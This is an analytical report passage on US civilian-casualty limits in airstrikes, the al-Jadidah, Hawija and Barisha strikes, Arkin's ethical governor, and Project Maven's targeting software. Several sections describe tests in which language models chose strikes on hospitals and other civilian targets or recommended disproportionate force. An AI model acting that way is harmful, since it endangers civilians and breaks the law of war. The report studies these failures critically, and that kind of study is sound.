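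The limit may still have had some effect. Gersten presumably asked only about strikes he could defend, and the prospect of waking a four-star general may have discouraged weaker requests. But Austin's answer returned the decision to the officer who had asked him for it. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, as quoted by The Cipher Brief, gives two reasons for referring risky strikes upward: senior commanders probably understand the wider situation better, and they have more resources for precautions, which could include another surveillance aircraft. By Gersten's account, Austin used neither advantage. When there was time, though, discussions took hours, so the check was weakest in urgent strikes, which made up most of the campaign.

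Headquarters also formally gave up some of its approval powers. Until late 2015, nearly every strike against Islamic State that put civilians at risk needed approval from Tampa, according to Military Times' *New rules in place for risking civilian casualties in Iraq* (2016). By April 2016, MacFarland could approve many of them, and lower-ranking officers could approve others. Colonel Steve Warren, a military spokesman, said headquarters delegated by type of target. After seeing enough strikes on oil trucks, for example, it might tell commanders that they no longer needed to submit those for review. He said the change meant faster strikes, not more civilian casualties. But headquarters can learn little from past strikes on oil trucks about who will be near the next one.

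The next change came on December 26, 2016, when MacFarland's successor, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, issued a directive. *US changes rules of engagement for Mosul fight in Iraq* (2017), an Associated Press story published by CFJC Today, reported that some coalition advisers working with Iraqi units could now call in airstrikes without going through a strike cell, one of the operations centres that directed most of the air war. Townsend called the adjustments minor and said the coalition's tolerance for civilian casualties had not changed. His spokesman said that Townsend could now delegate approval of certain strikes, but that a coalition officer and an Iraqi officer still had to approve each one.

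These statements concern who may approve a strike and contain no new casualty limit. Human Rights Watch's *Iraq Airstrike Vetting Changes Raise Concerns* (2017) argued that the changes still left less time and information for estimating how many civilians were at risk. Both could be accurate, because if planners overlook more of the people in a building, strikes that endanger more civilians will be allowed under the same limit.

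### The al-Jadidah strike

Less than three months later, a US aircraft carried out the Mosul strike mentioned earlier, on a house in the al-Jadidah district. Brigadier General John Richardson approved the strike at a strike cell in Erbil, so the shortcut for advisers doesn't explain what happened. But the directive had also ended a requirement for the Baghdad strike cell to clear individual strikes.

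*Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* (Isler, 2017) reports that the planners knew Iraqi troops had held the same front line for three days, with the house in view, and had seen no civilians enter or use it. The planners also knew from Coalition surveillance that Islamic State fighters had forced families out of their homes, prepared fighting positions and planted explosives in the area. The Iraqis began their advance at about seven o'clock on the morning of March 17, and two snipers on the second floor of the house opened fire on them.

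Richardson's staff checked past reports on the civilian population and chose a 500-pound-class guided bomb with a delayed fuse, expecting its effects to stay on the second floor. Later engineering analysis supported this expectation, finding that the bomb alone should have damaged no more than 16 to 20 per cent of the building. The strike, at 8:24, was the sixth of 81 weapons engagements in support of the Iraqi advance that day.

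The staff didn't know that between 101 and 137 civilians were sheltering on the lower floors. Survivors and witnesses told the investigators that a local elder had invited the civilians in because his house was the strongest in the neighbourhood (Copp, 2017, *Pentagon*). The staff also didn't know that Islamic State had stored about 1,000 pounds of explosives at the back of the second floor. The bomb set them off and the house collapsed, killing 101 civilians inside and four next door. Witnesses and news media reported that another 36 people might have been there, but the investigators could not establish what had happened to them.

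Isler concluded that the strike was lawful and that Richardson "could not have predicted" the civilians' presence. The second conclusion is hard to accept. A man who had stayed in the house told Human Rights Watch that Islamic State ordered at least 45 families out of a four-block area on March 9, and that about 140 people had reached the house by March 15. Many of them may have arrived before the Iraqi troops took up their positions, so three days without seeing anyone enter was weak evidence that the house was empty. The coalition had also watched the evictions, so it had reason to expect the families to shelter in other buildings. Defense Daily reported that Central Command received conflicting information before the strike about whether the risk to civilians was high.

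Isler also found that Richardson would have refused the strike had he known how many people were inside, so the failure came before the proportionality judgement. Because the planners expected no civilian casualties, the strike would have passed even a cut-off value of zero. A rule requiring staff to assume people are indoors unless recent observation shows otherwise would have been more likely to stop it.

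Low-collateral versions of the bomb existed, but the strike director said his cell typically saved them for strikes on protected sites such as schools and mosques. A smaller explosion might have spared the house, but it might still have set off the hidden explosives.

In June 2015, Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, in northern Iraq, after US commanders had approved the target. Secondary explosions killed at least 85 civilians. Planners had known about the explosives stored there, and a Dutch government email from that month put the amount at probably more than 18,000 kilograms. According to US documents quoted by The Intercept (2022), planners expected the weapons to affect only one civilian structure, a shed.

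Central Command's chief of targets wrote that his staff had "spent hours working and reworking this target" to make the estimate "executable". He defended the estimate as accurate because the method excludes secondary explosions. The reworking may well have reduced the danger from the bombs, but it did nothing about the larger danger from the factory's explosives.

Smaller failures were common. Khan (2021) examined 1,311 US military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria for the New York Times. In urgent strikes, staff often relied on a quick look at a video feed, and some reported "no civilian presence" while families slept indoors during Ramadan. The military accepted 216 of the reports as credible. In more than half of those, the strike killed one or two civilians who entered the target area after the weapon was launched. No casualty limit could have prevented those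 deaths, because the civilians arrived after planners had made their estimate.

### Removal in 2018

The Pentagon removed the cut-off value through CJCSI 3160.01C, the classified successor to the 2015 instruction, and described the removal as one of the lessons of the campaign against Islamic State. Its spokesman Mike Howard told Defense Daily that the Pentagon did not find the values "to be either effective or useful". It is unclear how the Pentagon judged their effectiveness, since Howard also held that the effect of a single estimation tool is hard to isolate.

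David Deptula, a retired general who was Wald's deputy on the night of the Omar strike, objects to the zero limit. He is right that it was stricter than the law. He also argues that it backfired by prolonging the war against Islamic State, which gave the group more time to commit atrocities. Enemy fighters can also exploit such a policy. A former senior officer told BuzzFeed News that once a president announces it, the fighters will never travel without a woman and a child in the car.

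Deptula's argument is hard to reconcile with Gersten's experience. If senior commanders approved every request to exceed the limit, a limit of zero cannot have blocked many of the strikes that officers asked for. It may still have delayed strikes or discouraged officers from asking. The rules were also probably tighter in the first year of the campaign than when Gersten was calling Austin.

Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on human rights from 2016 to 2018, saw the cut-off value as a "forcing mechanism". She argued that without it or something like it, nothing obliges commanders to discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable. Gersten remembered the number as a way to end such discussions. A cut-off can do both, because it requires discussion of strikes above the limit and makes it easy to skip discussion of strikes below it. A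 limit of 30 therefore leaves many strikes undiscussed.

Garlasco's more basic objection was that nobody checked the estimates against actual deaths, so he saw little purpose in comparing them with a limit. He preferred what he called civilian harm mitigation, a cycle of training, planning, casualty tracking, investigation and payments to victims, with the lessons used in later training. His criticism is strongest where estimates are far too low, as at Hawija. But a commander can still learn from a rough estimate that a building is probably full, so Holewinski's argument holds even when estimates are somewhat inaccurate.

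Chris Woods, the journalist who wrote about the Omar strike, directed Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties. He said he might have worried less about the removal if the military had a reliable way to learn from its mistakes. He also said that the lower the cut-off value, the better the outcome for civilians, a claim that data can test.

### Testing Woods's claim

The largest reported increase in deaths came in Afghanistan, after the United States relaxed its rules of engagement in 2017. Crawford (2020), in *Afghanistan’s Rising Civilian Death Toll Due to Airstrikes, 2017-2020*, found that the number of civilians killed by US-led airstrikes rose by 330 per cent between 2016 and 2019. Mother Jones' *After Trump Loosened the Rules of Engagement, Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan Rose* gives the annual totals as 154 in 2017, 393 in 2018 and 546 in 2019. Gul (2020), in *US Slams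 New Study on Afghan Civilian Casualties*, reported that the US military called Crawford's analysis one-sided and said it relied on disputed data.

Even if the totals are right, they don't show how deadly the average strike was. Deaths rose about three and a half times between 2017 and 2019. If the number of strikes had risen by the same factor, the average strike would have been no deadlier. Looser rules could still have caused the rise by allowing more strikes, but that is a different effect from accepting more deaths in each one.

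Civilian deaths in Afghanistan had earlier fallen when the rules were tightened. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal ordered troops to break off fights with the Taliban if calling in artillery or aircraft would endanger civilians. The order contained no casualty limit. Military officials credited it with a marked fall in deaths caused by Western forces, from 151 in roughly the same period a year before, though the Los Angeles Times (2009) cautioned that the new data covered a short time. In the foreword to a later report co-written by the researcher Rachel Reid, someone who had worked on the reforms writes that the NATO-led force cut its share of civilian deaths from 39 per cent in 2008 to 9 per cent in 2012 "while advancing the mission", and gives most of the credit to leadership, training and feedback from data.

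One side's share of civilian deaths can also fall because the other side is killing more people. According to Task & Purpose's *What Mattis' New Rules of Engagement Mean for the War in Afghanistan*, the United Nations counted 2,777 civilian deaths in the Afghan conflict in 2010, 15 per cent more than the year before, even as deaths from coalition airstrikes fell. The article also describes Taliban fighters ambushing troops and then hiding among civilians, as Deptula would predict. But the fighting grew in 2010 for other reasons, including the arrival of more US troops, so these figures don't show that restraint caused the rise in deaths.

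The evidence from Iraq and Syria is no clearer. Time reported an Airwars estimate that US-led strikes killed as many as 1,062 civilians in August 2017. This was after Townsend's directive, but also during heavy fighting in crowded cities. Townsend blamed the deaths on that fighting and on Islamic State's use of civilians. The Hawija disaster happened in 2015, when the limit for most targets was still zero.

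Woods is probably right that civilians fare better when commanders are clearly told to show restraint. The data support this for whole packages of rules and training, but they don't isolate the effect of the cut-off value. The military may be able to isolate it, because cut-off values changed from block to block and hour to hour. Analysts with access to the strike records could compare similar strikes under different limits, provided that someone had investigated who died.

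### Whether a limit has returned

In June 2021 it was still open whether a planned Pentagon instruction on civilian harm would restore the cut-off value or introduce an alternative without numbers. Holewinski expected the instruction to deal mostly with investigations and payments to victims. The Pentagon issued a broader action plan on civilian harm in 2022.

A new limit could exist without public notice, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that there is none. The removal of the previous limit in 2018 attracted little attention for three years. A president or defense secretary who wanted a limit for one campaign could also put it in that campaign's classified rules of engagement without restoring it to the estimation method.

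## Software designed to judge proportionality

The US cut-off value determined who had to decide on a strike, and that person judged whether the harm would be excessive. In the late 2000s, while US forces were still using the value, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his group at the Georgia Institute of Technology built prototype software meant to make that judgment. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits.

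Software that judges proportionality can follow three designs. A hard limit rejects every strike that breaks a fixed rule or exceeds a fixed number. A weighted score lets a larger military advantage make up for more civilian harm. Free judgement leaves the decision to a language model, which receives a description of the situation but no number or formula to apply. Arkin's governor combined hard limits with something close to a weighted score. Most of the recent tests concern free judgement.

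### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, described the prototype, which ran in a robot simulator. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), a survey of the field, calls it the first program generally credited with ethical reasoning. The governor sat between the part of an armed robot that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out. Whenever the robot proposed to fire, the governor ran four checks:

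1. **Identification.** The robot's sensors assign the target to a class, such as "combatant", with a measure of certainty. The certainty has to reach a threshold that people set before the mission.
2. **Prohibitions.** These are logical statements taken from the law of war and the rules of engagement. One of them forbids firing at a target close to a cultural landmark. A single match blocks the shot.
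3. **Obligations.** At least one rule of engagement has to require the attack. Otherwise the robot holds its fire, even if nothing forbids the shot.
4. **Proportionality.** The governor looks for a way to attack whose expected harm is acceptable given the target's military necessity.

For the fourth check, the governor starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release position that would neutralise the target without breaking a prohibition. It estimates the "carnage" for each position and keeps the lowest figure. If that figure is still too high for the stated military necessity, it moves to a less effective weapon and searches again. If no weapon passes, the robot doesn't fire.

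Suppose planners rate a rocket truck as a target of medium necessity, and medium necessity allows three civilian deaths. The robot's large bomb would kill at least seven civilians from any position, its small bomb four and its missile two. The governor rejects both bombs and selects the missile.

If the street were emptier, the large bomb might kill three civilians and the missile one. The large bomb would pass, and the published procedure would stop without trying the missile. If the missile would also have destroyed the truck, the governor's selection of the bomb would cause two avoidable deaths, which the duty of precaution forbids. A programmer could fix this by making the procedure check all the weapons.

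The governor relied on people to define the mission, write the rules, set the certainty thresholds and authorise lethal force. Two people had to approve any change to the rules that encoded the law of war. Someone also had to accept responsibility before the mission, and *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) presented a companion prototype to advise on that step.

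### Who sets the necessity value

The governor's proportionality procedure takes military necessity as an input and does not calculate it. If the planners in the first example had rated the truck "high", and "high" allowed eight deaths, the governor would have selected the large bomb and accepted seven deaths. Someone has to decide how important the truck is and how many deaths each level of importance allows. Those two decisions make up most of the proportionality judgement, and the software only performs a search and a comparison.

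*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), another survey, similarly concludes that no known ethical governor could make the inference needed to tell whether a response is proportional. The survey is more favourable to hard constraints on conditions a program can check. A system that satisfies such a constraint will never enter the forbidden state, and it can report which constraint stopped it.

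Arkin's 2017 chapter on autonomous weapons for UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, comes closest to a reply. He wrote that a robot, like a soldier, acts only within a mission that a commander has defined, and that the governor required an obligation derived from a human commander before any attack. On this view, the governor is meant to enforce human judgement, so having people supply the necessity value is not a defect.

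That is a reasonable defence of the governor as an enforcement tool, but it implies that the software doesn't judge proportionality. Arkin also expected that robots might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they don't need to shoot to protect themselves, feel no fear or anger, and can combine more sensor data in less time. These advantages mostly help a robot identify a target and hold fire when in doubt, and none of them helps it decide how many civilian deaths would be justified to destroy a rocket truck.

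For the identification step, Arkin's group assumed that robots would eventually be able to tell targets apart accurately despite the confusion of battle. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that this is the hard part, especially where fighters wear no uniform. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) adds that governors evaluate single actions or short plans and don't track behaviour as it accumulates. Like a casualty limit on each strike, a governor therefore doesn't cap total casualties over a campaign.

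In an early report, which Schneier (2008) quoted in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, Arkin called the project's steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision". In 2017 he still thought that battlefield use of such technology was probably a decade or two away.

### Language models in a simulated war

Language models offer a way to avoid writing explicit rules. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), from the German defence company HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, outlines an assistant that helps an operator find an eligible target by chat while "implicitly considering" the rules of engagement. It insists that the human remain the sole decision-maker. But the operator cannot inspect a rule that is only implicit in the software, whereas Arkin's governor could identify the prohibition that had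 blocked a shot.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested what three general-purpose models would do with no limit or formula. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, all since superseded. In each simulation, one model played six fictional countries over 14 days, starting just after one of them had launched a surprise missile and air attack on a neighbour. Each day, every country could send messages and choose up to three actions from a list of 30. The list ranged from peace talks to air strikes and included five strikes on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, ten each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

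To measure tolerance for civilian harm, Drinkall turned the US cut-off value into a score. Drinkall assigned a casualty value to each strike on a dual-use or civilian target after the models had chosen it, rather than giving them a limit in advance. The value for each kind of target was the average number of deaths in the three deadliest clearly identifiable attacks from 2015 to 2024, taken from a database of conflict deaths kept at Uppsala University in Sweden. A bridge scored 5, a power station 10, a railway station 30 and a hospital 210.

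| Result | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | About two thirds | About one third | About one sixth |
| Civilian-target strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Average casualty value per strike, days 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Average casualty value per strike, days 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

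Strikes on purely civilian targets fail the test of distinction, so the question of proportionality does not arise. Such strikes were a small share of the models' actions, since six countries could take up to 252 actions in a simulation. But the share of simulations with at least one such strike on an average day rose from 2.5 per cent early in the war to 25.3 per cent late in the war. For LLaMA-3.1, the late figure was 47.3 per cent.

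Only some of the differences between the models were statistically significant. LLaMA-3.1 was significantly more likely than either of the others to strike a civilian target at least once, but it differed significantly only from Gemini-2.5 in the number of such strikes. The three models barely differed in strikes on dual-use targets.

Region mattered less than the choice of model. Drinkall found no significant regional difference in strikes on civilian targets. But Gemini-2.5 chose 1.8 times as many dual-use strikes in the Middle East as in the South China Sea, and Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 each chose about 1.5 times as many in Eastern Europe. With ten simulations per model and region, the study could easily have missed smaller differences.

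These results are better evidence about distinction than about proportionality. Drinkall's casualty values don't depend on the time of day, warnings or the number of people nearby, and the hospital value is high mainly because one of its three attacks killed 471 people. Strikes on military targets have no casualty value, even if many civilians live nearby. Drinkall also didn't score military advantage, so a high value means that a strike would probably kill many people but doesn't show whether the deaths would be excessive.

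The set-up may also have encouraged violence. Half of the available actions were strikes, as Drinkall acknowledges, and the story began in the middle of a war. There were no human players for comparison, so nobody can tell whether officers given the same options would have chosen fewer dual-use targets, though they would presumably have bombed fewer hospitals.

### A score that depends on trust

Maathuis and Cools (2025) used a weighted score in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*. They simulated a planner and an AI assistant assessing a cyberattack on the air-defence network of a coastal city. The attack would shut down the network's servers for an hour so that aircraft could get through, but it might cut hospital data links and disrupt shipping control. The simulation is a set of equations that track the planner's expertise and workload, the assistant's competence, their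 shared awareness of the situation, the planner's trust in the assistant, and the authority delegated to it. No real planner or AI system took part.

Authority changes according to this equation, with the weights used in the example:

change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

With trust starting at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35, the change is +0.18, so the assistant gains authority. A separate proportionality score compares military advantage with collateral damage, and the strike counts as acceptable while the score is positive. Maathuis and Cools give no formula for this score, but they say part of the military advantage depends on the assistant's authority.

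In the first half of the simulated hour, the planner and the assistant learn from each other, and the score stays slightly above zero. Then trust collapses, and the assistant quickly loses its authority. Maathuis and Cools attribute the collapse to the high uncertainty. Military advantage turns negative while the expected civilian harm stays high. The score is positive for only 44 per cent of the hour, so the team must delay, replan or call off the attack.

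At the starting values, the terms for shared awareness and uncertainty in the authority equation cancel out exactly, so authority keeps rising as long as trust is above zero. Besides uncertainty, this collapse must therefore involve a loss of shared awareness or another part of the simulation, such as the rule that reduces authority when the planner is overloaded.

Maathuis and Cools take the result as a sign that their model works, since it makes the team more cautious when the situation is unclear. Caution is sensible, but the score produces it in the wrong way, by lowering the value of the target. Shutting down the air defences is worth the same to the attacker whether or not the planner trusts the software. Doubt about the hospital links should instead raise the expected harm or lead the team to find out more.

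The same link could also make a strike look more acceptable than it is. If a planner came to trust the assistant too much, the assistant's authority would rise, which would raise the calculated military advantage. The score could then turn positive even though nothing about the air defences or the hospital had changed. This flaw is in one simulation, built to study teamwork, but any weighted score can go wrong in this way if its measure of advantage includes something other than the value of the target.

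### Tests from 2026

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models in January and February 2026 on 136 scenarios drawn from conflicts since 1945, with names and places disguised. It measured how often the course of action each model recommended complied with the law of war. Claude Opus 4.6 did best at 92.0 per cent, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.0. Three large open models scored between 75.6 and 82.2 per cent. Three models small enough to run on a laptop scored between 31.0 and 38.5 per cent, and compressing them further to save memory lowered one model's score to 7.5 per cent.

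Disproportionate force was the most common violation, making up 38 per cent of the total across all nine models. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that the law protects them. The leading models made subtler errors, such as misjudging proportionality when a scenario had several competing objectives. Letting models reason at length before answering raised compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average, and brought Claude Opus 4.6 to 94.5 per cent. Stronger models have since replaced the leading ones and would probably score higher.

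The models also handled missing information poorly. When the scenarios gave troop numbers but left out details about terrain and nearby civilians, the models often just compared the troop numbers. They didn't usually ask for the missing facts or become more cautious. An officer or model that recommends a strike without knowing who lives nearby has not made a proportionality judgement.

Johns, Jin and colleagues took a simpler approach in *ARMOR 2025* (May 2026). They gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions on US military law and ethics, and reported average scores from 81.1 to 95.4 per cent. One question describes a target whose destruction would bring a "significant" advantage and probably cause 15 civilian casualties. The correct answer restates the proportionality rule and the duty of precaution, and the models aren't asked to judge whether 15 casualties would be excessive.

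GPT-4o tied for the top score on this test, yet in Drinkall's simulations it struck civilian targets in about a third of runs. The two tests differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that a model can score well on questions about the rule and still not follow it when nobody asks about the law.

The most useful comparison of designs is a side experiment in *WARBENCH*. Li and colleagues graded the answers with language models, which followed checklists written by experts in military law. For proportionality, the models used the checklist to compare expected advantage with expected harm on the basis of past cases. On 27 scenarios, the researchers also had five models judge without the checklists and compared both sets of verdicts with those of human experts. The models agreed with the experts 88.9 per cent of the time with the checklists and 71.1 per cent without them.

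The published error rates imply that 14 of the 27 recommendations were unlawful, so the five models had 70 chances in total to catch a violation. They missed 11 with the checklists and 26 without. The sample is small, and some of the improvement may come from the checklists leading the models to reason like the experts who graded them. Still, missing more than a third of violations without the checklists is a poor record, especially since the models only had to assess an existing plan.

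### How each design can loosen

If a headquarters wants more strikes to pass under a hard limit, it has to raise the number or change the casualty estimates. Raising the number normally leaves an order that investigators can find later, even if it is classified. With a weighted score, staff can get more strikes through by rating more targets as highly important, without changing the official rule. Each rating may look reasonable on its own, so this erosion would be harder to spot.

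If a language model judges proportionality freely, the headquarters could loosen the limit by accident, without anyone signing an order about civilian casualties. A contractor might replace the model with a cheaper or faster one. In Drinkall's simulations, replacing Gemini-2.5 with LLaMA-3.1 would have meant almost four times as many strikes on civilian targets. Testing each new model before use would help, provided the tests resemble the decisions it will support.

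Hard limits are the best of the three for rules that a program can check. Removing the five civilian targets from Drinkall's list would have brought strikes on them to zero for all three models. It would not have changed the 15 to 17 dual-use strikes per simulation, which are the ones that require a proportionality judgement. A checklist like the one in *WARBENCH* could help a person or a model make that judgement more consistently. But whoever writes the checklist has to decide in advance how much harm is too much for a given advantage, as Arkin's planners did when they set the necessity value.

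## Project Maven in Somalia, Syria and Iraq

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone video and satellite images. It began in April 2017, and US forces had deployed its software by the end of that year. Maven works near the start of the targeting pipeline, where it influences which people and vehicles the operators look at. Unlike Arkin's governor, it does not weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

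Most of what is public about Maven's early years comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote a book on the programme. Maven's official purpose was to sort through drone footage, but Manson (2026) reports in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an extract from the book, that Maven's chief, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, intended from the start to use it for targeting. He wanted US forces to make fewer mistakes that killed civilians, allies or their own troops. He also argued that the software would improve only if troops used it in real wars before it was reliable.

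### What an operator sees

Before Maven, five people might watch drone video all day and still miss a lot, according to the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). Computer vision automates part of that work. Engineers train a model on images in which people have marked and labelled the objects, using as many as 10,000 images for one algorithm. The model then searches new video for similar shapes.

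*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) describes the demonstration that won over the Pentagon's leadership, in which a white dot appeared on the screen whenever a particular kind of object came into view. Manson compares the general effect to a film scene in a marketplace where labels such as "motorbike" and "basket" pop up over everything. Cukor wanted operators to be able to click on a dot, take its coordinates and use them for an attack. The software company Palantir later built the platform for this, the Maven Smart System, which combines the detections with other intelligence such as intercepted signals.

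A "vehicle" label is not enough for positive identification, because someone still has to establish who is inside and whether they are fighters. A van full of farm workers can look exactly like a van full of fighters from the air, so this check would be needed even if the detector never mislabelled a vehicle.

Early detectors often made mistakes, such as labelling clouds in Somalia as flying school buses and trees in Afghanistan as people, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book. Models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30 per cent of the time in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle. It is unclear whether these percentages measure the share of labels that were correct or the share of objects that the software found. Operators can easily dismiss a flying school bus, so that error is less dangerous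 than wrongly assuming that the passengers of a correctly labelled van are fighters.

The same review contains the best example of how Maven could protect civilians. US forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. It had taken the analyst 40 seconds to see him. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second. That speed could save lives if false alarms are rare enough for operators to keep paying attention.

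### The first deployment in Somalia

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on Manson's book, reports that the Maven team introduced its algorithms in December 2017 at Baledogle, a Somali airbase used by US special forces. The team had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led the work of integrating Maven, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known US wars. Manson writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high", which can only have been true for the programme, since a mistaken strike is no less deadly in Somalia than elsewhere.

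The special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. Kraus quotes Manson's remark that it "may as well have been in a closet". With help from a contractor, they later found that it could sometimes pick out people and vehicles. During one live raid, it detected someone hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen, but more than half of its detections were wrong overall.

### The van near Barisha

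On the night of October 26, 2019, US special forces raided a compound near Barisha, in north-western Syria, where the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi was hiding. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi, who relies on Manson's book for the account of Maven's role, believes the vehicle was a van in which three men were driving home from work at an olive press.

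NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) reconstructs the strike from a Pentagon report that NPR obtained through a lawsuit. At 11:26 p.m. troops saw the van approach a junction where US forces had just been fighting. It turned towards the compound when US ground troops were about 344 metres ahead. The Americans watched it travel 165 metres without trying to ward it off. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots across the road, 15 to 20 metres in front of the van, and hit the van when it kept going.

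NPR calculated that even at 15 miles per hour, the driver would have had only two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. At that speed, he would have taken about 25 seconds to cover the 165 metres, enough time for an earlier warning. The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third man, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, lost his right hand.

If the flagged vehicle was the van, Maven's detection was correct. The troops then treated the van's movement as hostile, a judgement the software could not check. Without Maven, the van might have passed unnoticed, or it might have surprised the troops at closer range and they might have fired on it anyway.

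No casualty limit would have protected the three men, because a casualty estimate leaves out anyone the troops take for a fighter.

The Pentagon's reviewers concluded in June 2020 that the men were enemy fighters who had ignored warning fire. The evidence was thin:

- A pilot had reported secondary explosions, which would suggest weapons in the van, but the reviewers could not establish what had exploded.
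- An analyst recommended a top-secret annex setting out any intelligence that the men were fighters. Central Command found no record in 2023 that anyone had written it.
- The reviewers questioned the truthfulness of NPR's witnesses but apparently never contacted Barakat.
- They also held it against the photographs of the burnt van that the files lacked metadata, the embedded record of when and where someone took a picture. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, by a member of the monitoring group Airwars, points out that most social media companies strip this data automatically.

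The Pentagon opened a second review in 2023 but, according to Shabibi, never released the results.

### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of February 2, 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, after a drone attack on a US base in Jordan killed three troops. Later that month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped identify the targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she said. Her statement seems to have been the first in which the US military publicly linked AI to particular strikes.

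One of the strikes hit a parked car in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, had stepped out of his home after hearing noise overhead. He was standing a few metres from the car, and the explosion killed him.

Airwars and The Independent investigated his death together. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) and The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) give somewhat different accounts of what the military admitted. Put together, they give this sequence:

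| Date | US statement |
|---|---|
| Late 2024 | A civilian harm report finds it "more likely than not" that two civilians died |
| January 29, 2025 | A letter to the family offers condolences for al-Rawi's death without describing the strike |
| July 2025 | A Pentagon report confirms the death of one man and says officials have contacted his family |
| By March 2026 | Central Command says there is "no indication" that AI was used, and also that it has "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among those Moore described |

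Neither account explains why the reported number of deaths fell from two to one. The military has accepted that it killed al-Rawi, but not that AI helped select the car. Airwars' description of him as apparently the first acknowledged civilian victim of an AI-assisted strike combines the Pentagon's admission with Moore's statement about the whole operation. That inference is reasonable, since Moore was describing that night's targets, but computer vision may have played no part in finding this car.

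Airwars considers Central Command's two statements on AI contradictory, but both could be true if the investigators never checked what software the targeting staff had used. That is quite likely, because Airwars says that none of the hundreds of US civilian harm assessments it has reviewed has examined the technology behind a target's selection. If so, "no indication" is very weak evidence that AI was not involved.

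Central Command also told The Independent that it had found no errors in the vetting of the target or in the casualty estimate. This can be true even though a civilian died, because the US estimation method, as described earlier, leaves out pedestrians whose presence planners cannot predict, such as a man who walks outside seconds before impact. Better object detection could have helped only if it had picked him out in time for someone to divert the missile or call off the strike.

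### Human review

Moore's phrase "where there might be threats" implies that people still had to decide what each detection meant. The military's general position is that a person makes the final decision. One officer described his own part to Manson as "Accept. Accept. Accept." She considers the military's assurance insufficient because it doesn't address how long the person has to decide or whether they are likely to doubt the machine.

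Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the agency that runs Maven's computer vision, said in 2025 that the system could support 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. He also said that a 20-person team using Maven had outperformed the roughly 2,000 people who did the targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people split 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That might be enough time to reject a cloud that the system has labelled as a bus, but establishing who lives in a house can take days of observation.

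US military officials told Bloomberg that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30 per cent in some conditions. In defence of the system, a Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that its "superior technology" is critical to protecting civilians in war.

### Airwars' figures for Somalia

In November 2026 Shabibi tested that kind of claim against Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia, comparing the two years before Maven's arrival in December 2017 with the two years after. He published the analysis with Airwars and in The Intercept, under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The first three rows below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last is derived from them.

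| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from more deaths per strike on average.

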